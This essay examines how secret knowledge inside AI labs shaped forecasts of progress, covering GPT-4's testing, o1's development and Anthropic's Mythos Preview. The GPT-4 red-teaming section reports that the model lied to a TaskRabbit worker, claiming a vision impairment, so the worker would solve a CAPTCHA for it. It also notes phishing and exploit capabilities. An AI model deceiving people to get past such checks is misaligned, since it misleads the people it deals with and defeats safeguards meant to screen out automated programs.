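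RLHF was mainly public knowledge that forecasters overlooked. Labs kept the exact recipe for each product secret, but it mattered little. ChatGPT's popularity, by contrast, was unforeseen. It is harder to blame missed benchmark forecasts on ignorance of RLHF, because when OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice exams, the version without RLHF did as well on average as the version with it. Studying every RLHF paper would have helped a forecaster predict how useful chatbots would become, but would have helped little in predicting their exam scores.

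### Chinchilla, the better-kept secret

The Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind published in March 2022, describe how to divide a fixed amount of training computation between model size and data. Training takes roughly C = 6 × N × D computing operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. With C fixed, doubling the size of the model means halving the data. DeepMind found that labs had been making their models too big and training them on too little text, and that model size and data should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

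GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. For the same amount of computation, DeepMind's rule gives a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens. An outsider unaware of the rule might have judged progress by parameter counts. Knowing it would have led them to expect better models from the same computation and to stop treating size as a guide to ability.

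Buck and Anders report that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew this before DeepMind published it, but they give the claim one sentence and name no person, date or document. Buck talks to lab researchers regularly and says some of them occasionally tell him what seem to be important secrets, so the claim may well come from people who were there. But "knew" could mean that people at the labs had measured the same relationship, or only that they suspected GPT-3 had been trained on too little text. OpenAI cited DeepMind's paper in its later work on scaling, but that does not show when its own staff worked out the rule.

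If the claim is right, it is a case of secret knowledge, with a disclosure lag of unknown length that ended in March 2022.

### Seven months with a finished GPT-4

The August 2022 date comes from the system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Even before August 2022, OpenAI's staff had predicted parts of the model's performance from much smaller models.

One prediction concerned the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. For large language models the loss falls smoothly as computing power rises, along a curve that OpenAI wrote as:

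L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power used in training, b is negative, and c is the error that no amount of computing power would remove. OpenAI fitted a, b and c to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, then extended the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss. The prediction, made shortly after the training run began, was almost exactly right.

Loss does not measure whether a model can write a working program, so before training ended OpenAI recorded a similar prediction for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were close for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. OpenAI could not predict everything this way. Larger models had scored worse than smaller ones on one test of reasoning about past bets, but GPT-4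 reversed that pattern.

OpenAI began recruiting outside testers in August, as soon as training ended. More than 50 experts took part, in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, law and healthcare, and they used early versions with fewer safeguards than the model it later released. They were looking for ways in which GPT-4 could do harm, and the results were mixed:

- Testers who researched weapons with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines finished sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours. But its answers were often too vague to use, and longer answers contained more errors.
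- Cybersecurity experts found that it could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It could draft convincing phishing emails if the tester supplied background on the target.
- One tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a chemical database and a purchasing tool. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the combined system found similar compounds that were for sale.
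- The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. It could not. In one exercise, however, it asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment.

A forecaster with access to these results would have known that a model far more capable than ChatGPT existed. But a tester who had seen only the cybersecurity work might have expected less capability than GPT-4's exam scores showed.

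OpenAI also hired forecasters, chosen for their records in forecasting competitions. They were potentially the most interesting group because they had proven judgement and knew at least something about the unreleased model. OpenAI asked them how the timing of GPT-4's release, the publicity around it and the way OpenAI sold it would affect the race between AI developers, but not when the model would come out or what it would score. The forecasters predicted that delaying the release by another six months and launching more quietly would each slow the race. OpenAI did not report whether they had used the model, and it published no figures that could show whether inside knowledge had made their forecasts more accurate.

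Outside forecasters, including those in a large tournament that ran from June to October 2022, worked without access to GPT-4. When OpenAI released the model in March 2023, it scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. The best previously published result was 75.2%, from a Google model tuned for such tests. GPT-4 also placed around the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT, had placed around the bottom tenth. OpenAI gave no details of GPT-4's size, computing power, data or training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders therefore learned what the model could do but remained unsure how much of the gain came from size and how much from better methods.

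GPT-4's scores were secret knowledge for forecasts made between August 2022 and March 2023, and an unforeseen development for forecasts made in 2021.

### Bill Gates and the biology exam

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, knew OpenAI better than most outsiders. He had been meeting its staff since 2016 and had seen its work on language models, a robot arm and the video game Dota. Gates recalls in *The Age of AI has Begun* that in mid-2022 he challenged the company to train a model that could pass the Advanced Placement (AP) biology exam, which American high school students take for university credit. He thought this would take two or three years. In September OpenAI showed him a model that answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly and wrote answers to six open-ended ones. An outside expert gave it a 5, the highest grade.

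Accounts differ on the dates. Business Insider put the demonstration in August, two months after the challenge, while Gates, on a Microsoft Research podcast, recalled a gap of about six months. He published no record at the time. *Bill Gates says the 'age of A.I. has begun'* (Prakash, 2023) reported on his essay on 21 March 2023, a week after GPT-4's release. A forecast recalled after the event is weaker evidence than one recorded beforehand, because people who were surprised may remember their earlier doubts as stronger than they were. Still, in every account the model passed within months, and Fortune (2023) also reported that Gates had doubted OpenAI until he saw the demonstration.

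If Gates set the challenge in mid-2022, GPT-4 was probably already in training, since OpenAI finished it in August. If he had asked for a date, OpenAI could have told him that a much larger model was almost ready. That would surely have shortened his estimate, but perhaps not to a few months. Gates explained in the podcast that he had not expected language models, even GPT-3, to learn biology the way a student does from a textbook and then use it. Answers from a half-trained snapshot of GPT-4 might have shown him whether it could do that, but a figure for its expected loss would not have.

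OpenAI kept the timing of the pass secret, but Gates's surprise also came from his own low opinion of language models. The challenge was easier than it sounded. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-3.5 got a 4 on AP Biology, one grade below the top, and about 15% of human candidates get a 5. The GPT-3.5 that OpenAI tested may have been newer than any model Gates could have used in mid-2022, so its score does not prove that he ignored available evidence. It does suggest that the best models of the time were closer to passing than the two or three years he expected.

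Sébastien Bubeck, then a researcher at Microsoft, was unimpressed by GPT-3 and spent about a year trying to prove mathematically that transformers, the type of network behind the GPT models, could never reason. In the same podcast, he described presenting this work to Gates and Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, with a problem he thought no language model would be able to solve. Gates suggested trying it on GPT-4, which OpenAI had just shown him, and the model solved it at once.

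Secrecy delayed Bubeck's discovery of his error but did not cause it. He had inferred a permanent limit from one model's failures, and that inference would have been wrong even if OpenAI had never built GPT-4. A more cautious researcher with the same public information could have said that GPT-3 could not reason and left open whether a larger model could.

Lee also joined the secret project and wrote a report of about 200 pages on GPT-4's performance in medicine, which he could share with very few people. He and two co-authors then wrote a book about AI in healthcare before the model's release. Looking back, he said they had made "a bunch of guesses". They learned from using GPT-4 early how well it answered medical questions, but nobody yet knew how doctors would use it.

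Gates, Bubeck and Lee tell these stories because GPT-4 astonished them, so the stories are not a fair sample of forecasts.

### Bryan Caplan's bet

The economist Bryan Caplan made his forecast in public and bet money on it. On 9 January 2023 he reported that ChatGPT had scored 31 out of 100, a D, on the midterm exam from his labour economics course. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, offered him a bet, and Caplan published the terms in *AI Bet!*. Barnett would win if, by 30 January 2029, an AI got an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms, with one attempt at each and an A− counting as an A. Barnett paid the $500 stake in advance.

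GPT-4 came out two months later. Barnett gave it the same exam in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and awarded it 66 points. An A required 60. Caplan then graded a separate attempt and gave it 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class.

In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he had expected a C in 2023, a B in three years, and an even mixture of As and Bs by 2029. If each of the six exams had an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As, which would lose him the bet, would be 7 in 64, or about 11%. An AI that did well on one exam would tend to do well on the others, so his forecast implied a somewhat higher chance of losing. After seeing the A, he refused to concede but put his chance of winning at 10–15%.

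OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about five months before Caplan made his bet with Barnett, and anyone with access could have given it the exam in minutes. GPT-4's A on the exam changed Caplan's mind in March, so it would presumably have done so in January, and he would have turned Barnett down. Caplan first thought the exam had entered the training data through his blog, but training ended before he set the exam the previous autumn. Some fine-tuning continued until the release, but one economics midterm seems unlikely to have leaked into that stage.

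Secret knowledge therefore explains why Caplan expected a C in 2023, but it doesn't explain the bet itself well, because the bet ran for six years. There is no sign that Barnett had seen GPT-4 either. He argued from public facts that computers had gone in ten years from barely making sense of a simple sentence to getting a D on a demanding university exam, and that six more years of progress at anything like that pace would make As likely. The two men had much the same information and read it differently. The even odds show only that Barnett thought his chance of winning was above 50%, so the bet is weak evidence of how good his forecast was, but it does show that an outsider could reach the optimistic reading.

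Caplan's reading came from a base rate. He wrote, without giving data, that at least 95% of new technologies promise far too much and deliver too little. If 95% is right, a forecaster who gives every new technology a 5% chance of living up to its promoters' claims would be perfectly calibrated, like the forecaster in the coin game who saw neither toss. But someone forecasting this way would miss every technology that succeeded, as a reader pointed out in the comments under Caplan's post. To raise a 5% chance to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence 19 times as likely if the technology will succeed as if it won't, and one D on an exam isn't evidence that strong.

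The larger fault was that the base rate was for a different question from the bet, which was about exam grades. AI could get As in labour economics and still disappoint as a business tool. A base rate for exam grades would have come from language models' scores on written tests, which had been climbing quickly. Caplan gave up his figure as soon as he saw GPT-4's exam, writing, "Base rates have clearly failed me."

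## Reasoning models inside OpenAI before o1, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1 on 12 September 2024, reports that the new model solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for high-school students. GPT-4o solved 12%. The new model is a reasoning model, so unlike GPT-4o it does not start answering at once.

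As with RLHF, researchers had published most of the ingredients beforehand, in o1's case by May 2023. As with GPT-4, OpenAI developed the model in private. Around October or November 2023 some of the company's researchers became convinced that they had a version that worked, and OpenAI spent about ten more months developing it while reporters published fragments of the story.

### How a reasoning model works

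A language model solves more problems if it writes out its working. Rush and Ritter, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, a set of slides from late 2024, give the example of four baskets of fruit. Three hold 9 apples, 15 oranges and 14 bananas each, and the fourth holds two fewer of each fruit. A model that answers immediately has to produce the total, 146, in one step. A model that writes its working can first find that the three matching baskets hold 38 fruits each, or 114 together, and that the fourth holds 32, and then add 114 and 32. Researchers call this written working a chain of thought.

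OpenAI has not published its full recipe for training o1 to write good chains. OpenAI (2024) wrote in the model's system card that it used large-scale reinforcement learning, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made a method of this kind public in January 2025 with its R1 model. As researchers now understand it, the training works as follows:

1. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or coding tasks with tests.
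2. The model writes several chains for each problem, each ending in an answer.
3. The program gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model to make the rewarded chains more likely and the others less likely.
5. The improved model writes new chains, and the cycle repeats.

In symbols, training raises the probability of a right answer to a problem x, which is a sum over every chain z that the model might write:

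P(right | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(right | x, z)

The sum covers too many chains to list, so training uses a sample. In the simplest version, the reward for a chain z depends only on its answer, so the model can develop methods that no person showed it. RLHF, by contrast, depends on people being able to judge the answers.

This training needs a fairly capable model to start from. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and one wrong step ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time reaches the right answer in about 1% of its attempts (0.8^20 ≈ 0.01). At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. *Teaching AI to reason*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the approach did not seem to work before 2023 because chains of reasoning went wrong so quickly that there was nothing to reinforce. Noticing its own mistakes helps a model for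 the same reason. If a model that gets 90% of steps right catches and repairs half of its errors, its steps become 95% reliable and its success rate rises from 12% to 36%.

More computation at answer time raised o1's scores further. It scored 74% on AIME with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. Voting helps when wrong answers are scattered. If a model is right in 40% of its attempts and no single wrong answer comes up in more than 10%, a vote among 64 attempts almost always picks the right answer. But if the same wrong answer comes up in half the attempts, adding more attempts makes the vote more likely to pick it.

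A chart in OpenAI's announcement showed o1's AIME accuracy rising smoothly with computation, both in training and at answer time. The scale was logarithmic, so each further gain needed several times as much computation as the last. But there was plenty of room to spend more on each answer. Brown (2026) explained in *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, that training costs had grown rapidly while a ChatGPT answer without reasoning still cost less than a penny.

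### What anyone could read by May 2023

OpenAI published *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* in 2021. Its researchers had one model write many solutions to a school math problem and trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate which were correct. The system submitted the solution the verifier rated highest. This used more computation at answer time, much as o1 did three years later when a scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. But the model that wrote the solutions did not learn from the verifier's choices.

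In 2022, Stanford researchers published the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a method that added training to chain-of-thought reasoning. They had a model write chains of thought, kept the ones that led to right answers, trained the model on them and repeated the process. This is close to the training cycle described above.

In May 2023 OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People had marked individual steps in a model's solutions as right or wrong, and a reward model learned from these marks to score each step. This process reward model was better at picking out correct solutions than an outcome reward model, which scores only the finished solution. OpenAI also released the marks, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out in his newsletter essay _The Q* hypothesis_ (2023).

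Rush and Ritter also cite Andy Jones's 2021 study of board games, which found that a game-playing program could make up for less training by using more computing time to choose its moves.

The author lists were clues too. Jerry Tworek, who later led OpenAI's work on reasoning, co-wrote the 2021 paper, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was a co-author of the 2023 paper. Jakub Pachocki, who had led GPT-4's training, took part in a public discussion of mathematics and AI that OpenAI held in 2023.

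A careful reader could therefore have known in mid-2023 that OpenAI's senior researchers were interested in training models on problems with checkable answers, and roughly how they might do it. But nobody had published evidence that the gains would continue with far more computation or extend beyond school mathematics. In late 2024 Rush and Ritter still judged that the approach behind STaR was simple and had good results, but found no evidence that it taught a model to plan or correct itself.

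### Inside OpenAI, 2021 to 2023

In late 2021 Noam Brown, who had built programs that beat professional poker players, told Sutskever that human-level AI was still far off. In poker and other games, Brown had found that letting a program think before it acted could help as much as making it 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. Language models had no general way to do this, and Brown expected that finding one would take a long time. Sutskever agreed that they needed one but thought it might not be so hard. Brown, who later joined OpenAI, recounted this in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* and said that Sutskever and others at the company had already been working on the problem with some success. The interviewers mentioned a rumour that the project's codename was GPT-Zero, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

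Brown was then an outside expert, and his estimate was too pessimistic. Sutskever's optimism may have come partly from OpenAI's private experiments, but those had not yet produced a reasoning model. When forecasters made their predictions in 2021, o1 was mostly unforeseen.

Hunter Lightman, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, joined OpenAI in about spring 2022 and spent most of the next two and a half years trying to improve its models at mathematics. The company's team for this work was called MathGen. Lightman, Brown and their colleague Ilge Akkaya discussed the work in Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, recorded soon after o1's release. The researchers built several specialised systems for mathematics, and Brown recalled that a lot of the research did not work out.

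The turning point was a model that the team trained, after various fixes, with the method that led to o1. It scored higher on mathematics tests than any of the specialised systems. Lightman then read its chains of thought and saw that when the model got stuck, it wrote that something was wrong and went back to try another approach. The team called this backtracking. Lightman had long hoped to see it but had doubted that a system that predicts one token at a time would ever do it.

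Brown's group had discussed at length how to build backtracking into a model. They decided to try letting the model think for longer, at least as a baseline, and it began to backtrack without being designed to. This mattered later because a method that needs no special components is easier to scale up.

Brown told Latent Space that the evidence had built up gradually and became conclusive for him around October or November 2023. He was recalling this in 2025, after his project had succeeded, but a press report from the time gives his account some support.

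Colleagues had doubts even then. OpenAI was short of computing power, so any used for reasoning had to be taken from other work, and staff debated whether the result was important and would generalise. Some valued the work because it promised to get more out of limited training data, and had not thought of it mainly as a way to use more computation at answer time. Akkaya, who had been at the company for five and a half years, said the path had not been obvious to her "for the longest time".

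### The Q* leak, November 2023

OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Five days later, after Altman's return, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* cited two people who said that several researchers had written to the board before the firing about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. A fuller version of the story, CTech's *OpenAI scientists raised alarm on AI innovation before CEO was ousted*, named the project as Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). It reported that a new model, given vast computing resources, had solved mathematics problems at the level of grade-school pupils, and one source said this made researchers very optimistic. It also reported that OpenAI had merged its "Math Gen" and "Code Gen" teams into a group trying to improve the reasoning of existing models. Alex Wei of the 2025 Olympiad team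 told Scientific American about being on a team called MathGen, so the name survived or came back.

Reuters reported that it had not seen the letter, that the staff who had supposedly written it did not respond, and that it could not verify what Q* could do. One source said that Mira Murati, a senior executive, had acknowledged both the project and the letter in a message to staff. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the message had only told staff about certain media stories, without commenting on their accuracy.

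Denials followed within days. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing, as 9to5Mac reported. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* also reported that the board had never received the letter. Two more people told The Messenger that it was unclear whether anyone had written one, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023).

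All of these denials concerned the letter and its role in Altman's dismissal, not the existence of Q*. Platformer described Q* as a model that could solve basic mathematics problems. The Information, a technology news site, had also reported on Q*, and its account did not mention the letter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery Q-Star*. The problems that Q* solved had not been in its training data. A forecaster who dismissed the whole story because the letter was doubtful would have ignored the reports of what Q* could do, which were the part that mattered for predicting AI progress.

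The reported ability was harder to interpret than the project's existence. GPT-4 had already scored 92% on a standard set of grade-school word problems in OpenAI's own tests, so it was not obviously news that a model could solve such problems. The advance was in how the model had learned to solve them, which Reuters' reporters did not know.

As a rough illustration, suppose a reasonable forecaster had put a 20% chance on a lab having found an important new method, and thought a story like this was three times as likely to appear if it had. The leak should then have raised that chance to about 43%. A forecaster who thought companies' employees often exaggerate might have considered the story only one and a half times as likely, which gives 27%. Neither figure justifies confidence that a new kind of model was coming, but either would have justified giving the possibility more weight.

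### From Q* to Strawberry and o1, 2024

In early 2024 two people saw demonstrations that OpenAI staff told them were of Q*. The system answered difficult science and mathematics questions that commercial models could not. In May Reuters saw an internal document about the project, by then codenamed Strawberry, and in July it published *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’*.

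The document described what OpenAI wanted Strawberry to do but not how it worked, which one source called a tightly kept secret even inside the company. OpenAI hoped that its models would plan ahead, carry out long tasks and do research on the web without supervision. The sources said that Strawberry involved a special kind of post-training and resembled STaR.

Two months before o1 came out, a forecaster could have found a fairly good outline of its method in the STaR paper. However, the comparison to STaR came from one anonymous source, and the report included no test scores.

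By then some people outside OpenAI had private information about the coming release that most forecasters did not. Four people told Reuters that the company had been privately signalling to developers and others that it was close to releasing technology with far better reasoning.

Public clues could also mislead. When the codename leaked, many people assumed it referred to a popular joke about chatbots miscounting the r's in "strawberry". OpenAI's researchers had worried when they saw the joke that someone had leaked the name. Brown told the Sequoia Capital interviewers that the match was a coincidence as far as the researchers knew. Lightman understood that someone had been eating strawberries when the team needed a name.

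OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It solved 45% of the AIME problems with one attempt at each. The full o1 scored 74%, but customers did not get it until December. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, o1 scored 77% against GPT-4o's 51% and became the first model to beat the experts OpenAI had recruited. People preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for coding, mathematics and data analysis, but not for some ordinary writing tasks.

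OpenAI decided to hide o1's raw chains of thought from users and show them a summary instead. Its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the ability to monitor the model's thinking. But its announcement included complete chains from o1-preview for several problems.

### How far outsiders got

Lambert published a reconstruction on 24 November 2023, two days after the Q* story, based partly on the project's name. In reinforcement learning, a Q-value is an estimate of how good an action will turn out to be, and A* is a classic method for finding a path through a network of options. Lambert suggested that a model would propose several possible next steps at each point in a solution, forming a branching tree. A process reward model would score each step, and the language model would learn from the scores. Lambert also guessed that the "vast computing resources" were used to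 have AI models, rather than people, label all those steps.

He was right that OpenAI was applying reinforcement learning to long chains of reasoning, using a lot of computation and model-generated data. His guesses that it used tree search and rewarded each step now look mistaken, but they were sensible. OpenAI had published a paper on scoring steps only six months earlier, and tree search had helped DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players.

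Outsiders still did not fully understand o1 after its release. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described the models as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" prompting trick that people had used since 2022, which was correct but incomplete. The following week CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought OpenAI had trained o1 on step-by-step examples written by humans. But OpenAI's researchers had found that a model could do better by generating and improving its own chains of thought, as one of them explained in a company video that Rush and Ritter quote.

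Lambert's September account of o1 kept the rewards for each step and added a shallow search at answer time. On 4 December 2024, his Interconnects post *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* argued instead that o1 probably wrote one long chain of reasoning, and that its training probably relied on checkable answers without a reward for every step. OpenAI's chart of accuracy against computation at answer time had seemed to require a search, because it suggested that the company's researchers could set how hard the model looked for an answer. Lambert realised that they could have drawn such a chart without search by asking the model each question many times, grouping the answers by length and measuring each group's accuracy.

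Lambert also had some evidence from his own work. In the Tulu 3 project, researchers had trained a model with rewards only for final results, and for longer than was useful. The model began to write phrases such as "wait, let me check that" several times in a row. A reader of the essay replied that OpenAI had called o1 a model rather than a system, and that each chain of thought it had published followed a single path. For these reasons, the reader had doubted the search theory until Lambert's earlier posts made it seem plausible.

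Rush and Ritter considered four candidates for o1's method in their slides: training on the model's successful attempts, rewarding individual steps, searching a tree as AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero did, and training the model to correct its failed attempts. They listed points for and against each without choosing one. Tree search had the strongest record in games, for example, but it took a lot of computation and did not fit OpenAI's comments. Lambert's revised account still had AI judges giving feedback on some intermediate steps. On 21 January 2025 he described DeepSeek-R1 as the true replication of o1, 14 months after his first attempt to work out the method.

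The errors in these reconstructions mattered less for forecasting than they would for building a model, because tree search and a single long chain of thought both imply that a model gets better at mathematics when it can use more computation to reason. A forecaster who believed Lambert's mistaken theory of November 2023, and also believed that OpenAI had made it work, could have made a good forecast for the end of 2024, but the theory gave no way of knowing whether OpenAI had succeeded.

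### What exactly was secret

OpenAI's own researchers had published much of the basic idea behind its reasoning models. The company kept secret which of several published approaches had worked and the engineering that made it work at scale, details that rivals needed but forecasters did not.

The more important secret was the evidence that the method kept improving with more computation. Brown told Latent Space about an employee who left OpenAI for a competing lab after the discovery but before the release of o1. The employee knew about the Strawberry models and thought colleagues were making too much of them. The former employee reconsidered only after OpenAI announced o1 and people at the new lab became alarmed and changed their research plans. The anecdote is second-hand, but it involves someone who had the private information and still underrated it.

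It also suggests that the published papers and a year of press reports had not convinced the rival lab. OpenAI's announcement revealed little about the training method, but it proved that one existed and reported its scores. Other developers followed quickly, and by early December Lambert could list several rival reasoning models, including an early version of DeepSeek's R1 and one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years and that reasoning then spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in a few months.

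There are other explanations for that speed. Rivals may have learned more than that the method worked, since they could use o1-preview and study the published chains of thought. Some had probably started earlier. By November 2023, Lambert had been hearing about process reward models from researchers for six months, and at least one large company was rumoured to be building an enormous dataset with such methods. Those companies may have been working on a less effective version of the same idea, in which case they learned mainly where to put their effort from o1's release.

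Buck and Anders relay a report that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew the technique, which fits this history. The ideas were in print, and Reuters had published the comparison with STaR, so OpenAI's staff could naturally have thought that others had drawn the same conclusions. If the report is right, their inside knowledge would have made them worse at forecasting their rivals' progress, because they would have expected reasoning models from Google and Anthropic sooner than those companies could produce them.

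OpenAI probably kept the scores secret for less time than the evidence of scaling. It has not published the date on which a model first reached 74% on AIME, and the models demonstrated in early 2024 may have been much weaker. A forecaster who learned in November 2023 that the method worked would still have had to guess how fast it would improve.

Secrecy therefore explains most of the surprise at o1 for forecasts made between about November 2023 and September 2024, though the leaks gave forecasters some reason to expect it. OpenAI made the central fact public on 12 September 2024, in the chart of accuracy against computation. Before the release, OpenAI's staff had argued about whether people would be disappointed that o1 was not better at everything. Brown had wondered whether anybody would notice what the chart meant, and was surprised by how many did.

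## Scaffolding, agents and unreleased models, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, the month OpenAI announced o1, Boris Cherny joined Anthropic and started a side project that became Claude Code, a program that lets a Claude model write and run software on the user's computer. Anthropic's engineers used it for months before the company released a public preview in February 2025. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI kept some of their strongest models in-house while disclosing some of what those models could do.

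### How an agent program works

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent, which acts over many steps, programmers put the model inside a loop:

1. The program sends the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of everything done so far.
2. The model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running a test.
3. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the record.
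4. The cycle repeats until the model declares the job finished or reaches a limit on time or cost.

Suppose a model fixes a software bug in 20% of its attempts, and the program calling the model can test whether each fix works. Ten independent attempts will then produce at least one working fix 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). A forecaster who knew only the 20% figure would badly underestimate the system, even though the model itself has not improved. Without a test, the program cannot tell which attempt to keep, so ten attempts are little better than one. Retrying also doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

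### Claude Code inside Anthropic

Cherny did not set out to build a product. He said in Latent Space's *Claude Code* that there was no master plan and he had been trying out different ways to use the model. According to ZenML's *Building Claude Code*, he wanted to learn how Anthropic's own developer interface worked. His first version of Claude Code could not write code.

Colleagues took it up anyway. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, noticed how many engineers were using the tool and asked Cherny whether he was forcing them to, as Cherny recalled in Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026). Anthropic's staff then debated whether to release it, since keeping it internal might give the company an engineering advantage over its rivals. Foxxelabs' *The Accidental Revolution* quotes Cherny as saying, "We thought it could be our secret sauce." The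 public preview came about five months after he started.

Very little in Claude Code's design was secret, and outsiders had been building agent loops in the open for almost two years when it appeared. In March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4's release, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, which ran OpenAI's model in a loop with web search and a file store. At about the same time, the investor Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI, in which a model wrote its own list of tasks and worked through it. Anyone could read and copy the code for both. Paul Gauthier released Aider, a command-line program for editing code with a language model, the same year. In April 2024, researchers at Princeton University published SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software.

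Forecasters had some reason to discount these programs, because the early ones tended to repeat themselves and lose track of the goal. But small gains in reliability per step compound over a long task, so the same scaffold could work far better with a later model. Auto-GPT's failures therefore reflected the limits of the models available in 2023 rather than of agents in general.

Anthropic had private evidence that its own engineers chose to use an agent every day. Outsiders could have gathered something similar, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was on sale and they were already running it in scaffolds. Anthropic's staff also knew something about upcoming models. ZenML reports that the team designed Claude Code for the models it expected about six months ahead and kept the scaffolding thin because each new model made some of it obsolete. The most useful private information about scaffolding was therefore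 about future models. Amodei's surprise suggests that even the chief executive, who knew about both the scaffolding and the upcoming models, had not foreseen how quickly staff would adopt the tool.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. By late March, it was privately warning senior government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Axios also reported on 29 March that Fortune had obtained an unpublished Anthropic blog post, which described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities".

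Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. That day it published the model's *System Card* (2026) and gave access to a small number of partners. The company wrote that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The UK government's AI Security Institute then published its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reported an improvement over earlier models, most clearly in simulated attacks that take many steps.

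In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

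Mythos was about seven months of progress above the trend line, and six weeks of secrecy cannot account for that. A forecaster who extended the line to April 2026 would have been too low by that much whether they did so in mid-2025 or in January, before any Anthropic employee outside the project had used the model. Secrecy about whatever made Mythos better could explain more of the miss. Anthropic judged that the gains above trend came from something other than AI speeding up its research, but it said little about what. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, quotes the company as saying that its most direct evidence was also what it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because details of the advance were sensitive. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail. It has not published the date of the advance, so outsiders' forecasts that winter may have missed a secret its researchers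 already had in the autumn of 2025, or an unforeseen development in the last stages of training.

Using the model early could also mislead. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Mythos, taken from an internal checkpoint, from the much stronger version that partners received in April. Some published comparisons relied on the early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5 at cybersecurity, and this helped persuade sceptics that Mythos was ordinary. On several of the benchmarks in those comparisons, the best models also already scored close to the maximum, so a large difference in ability produced a small difference in score.

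Even after outsiders got access to Mythos Preview, it remained unclear how useful the model was for finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme for partners included up to $100 million in credits, so the number may have risen because people were searching harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of internet software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model.

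### OpenAI's mathematics model and Anthropic's Model 2

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried.

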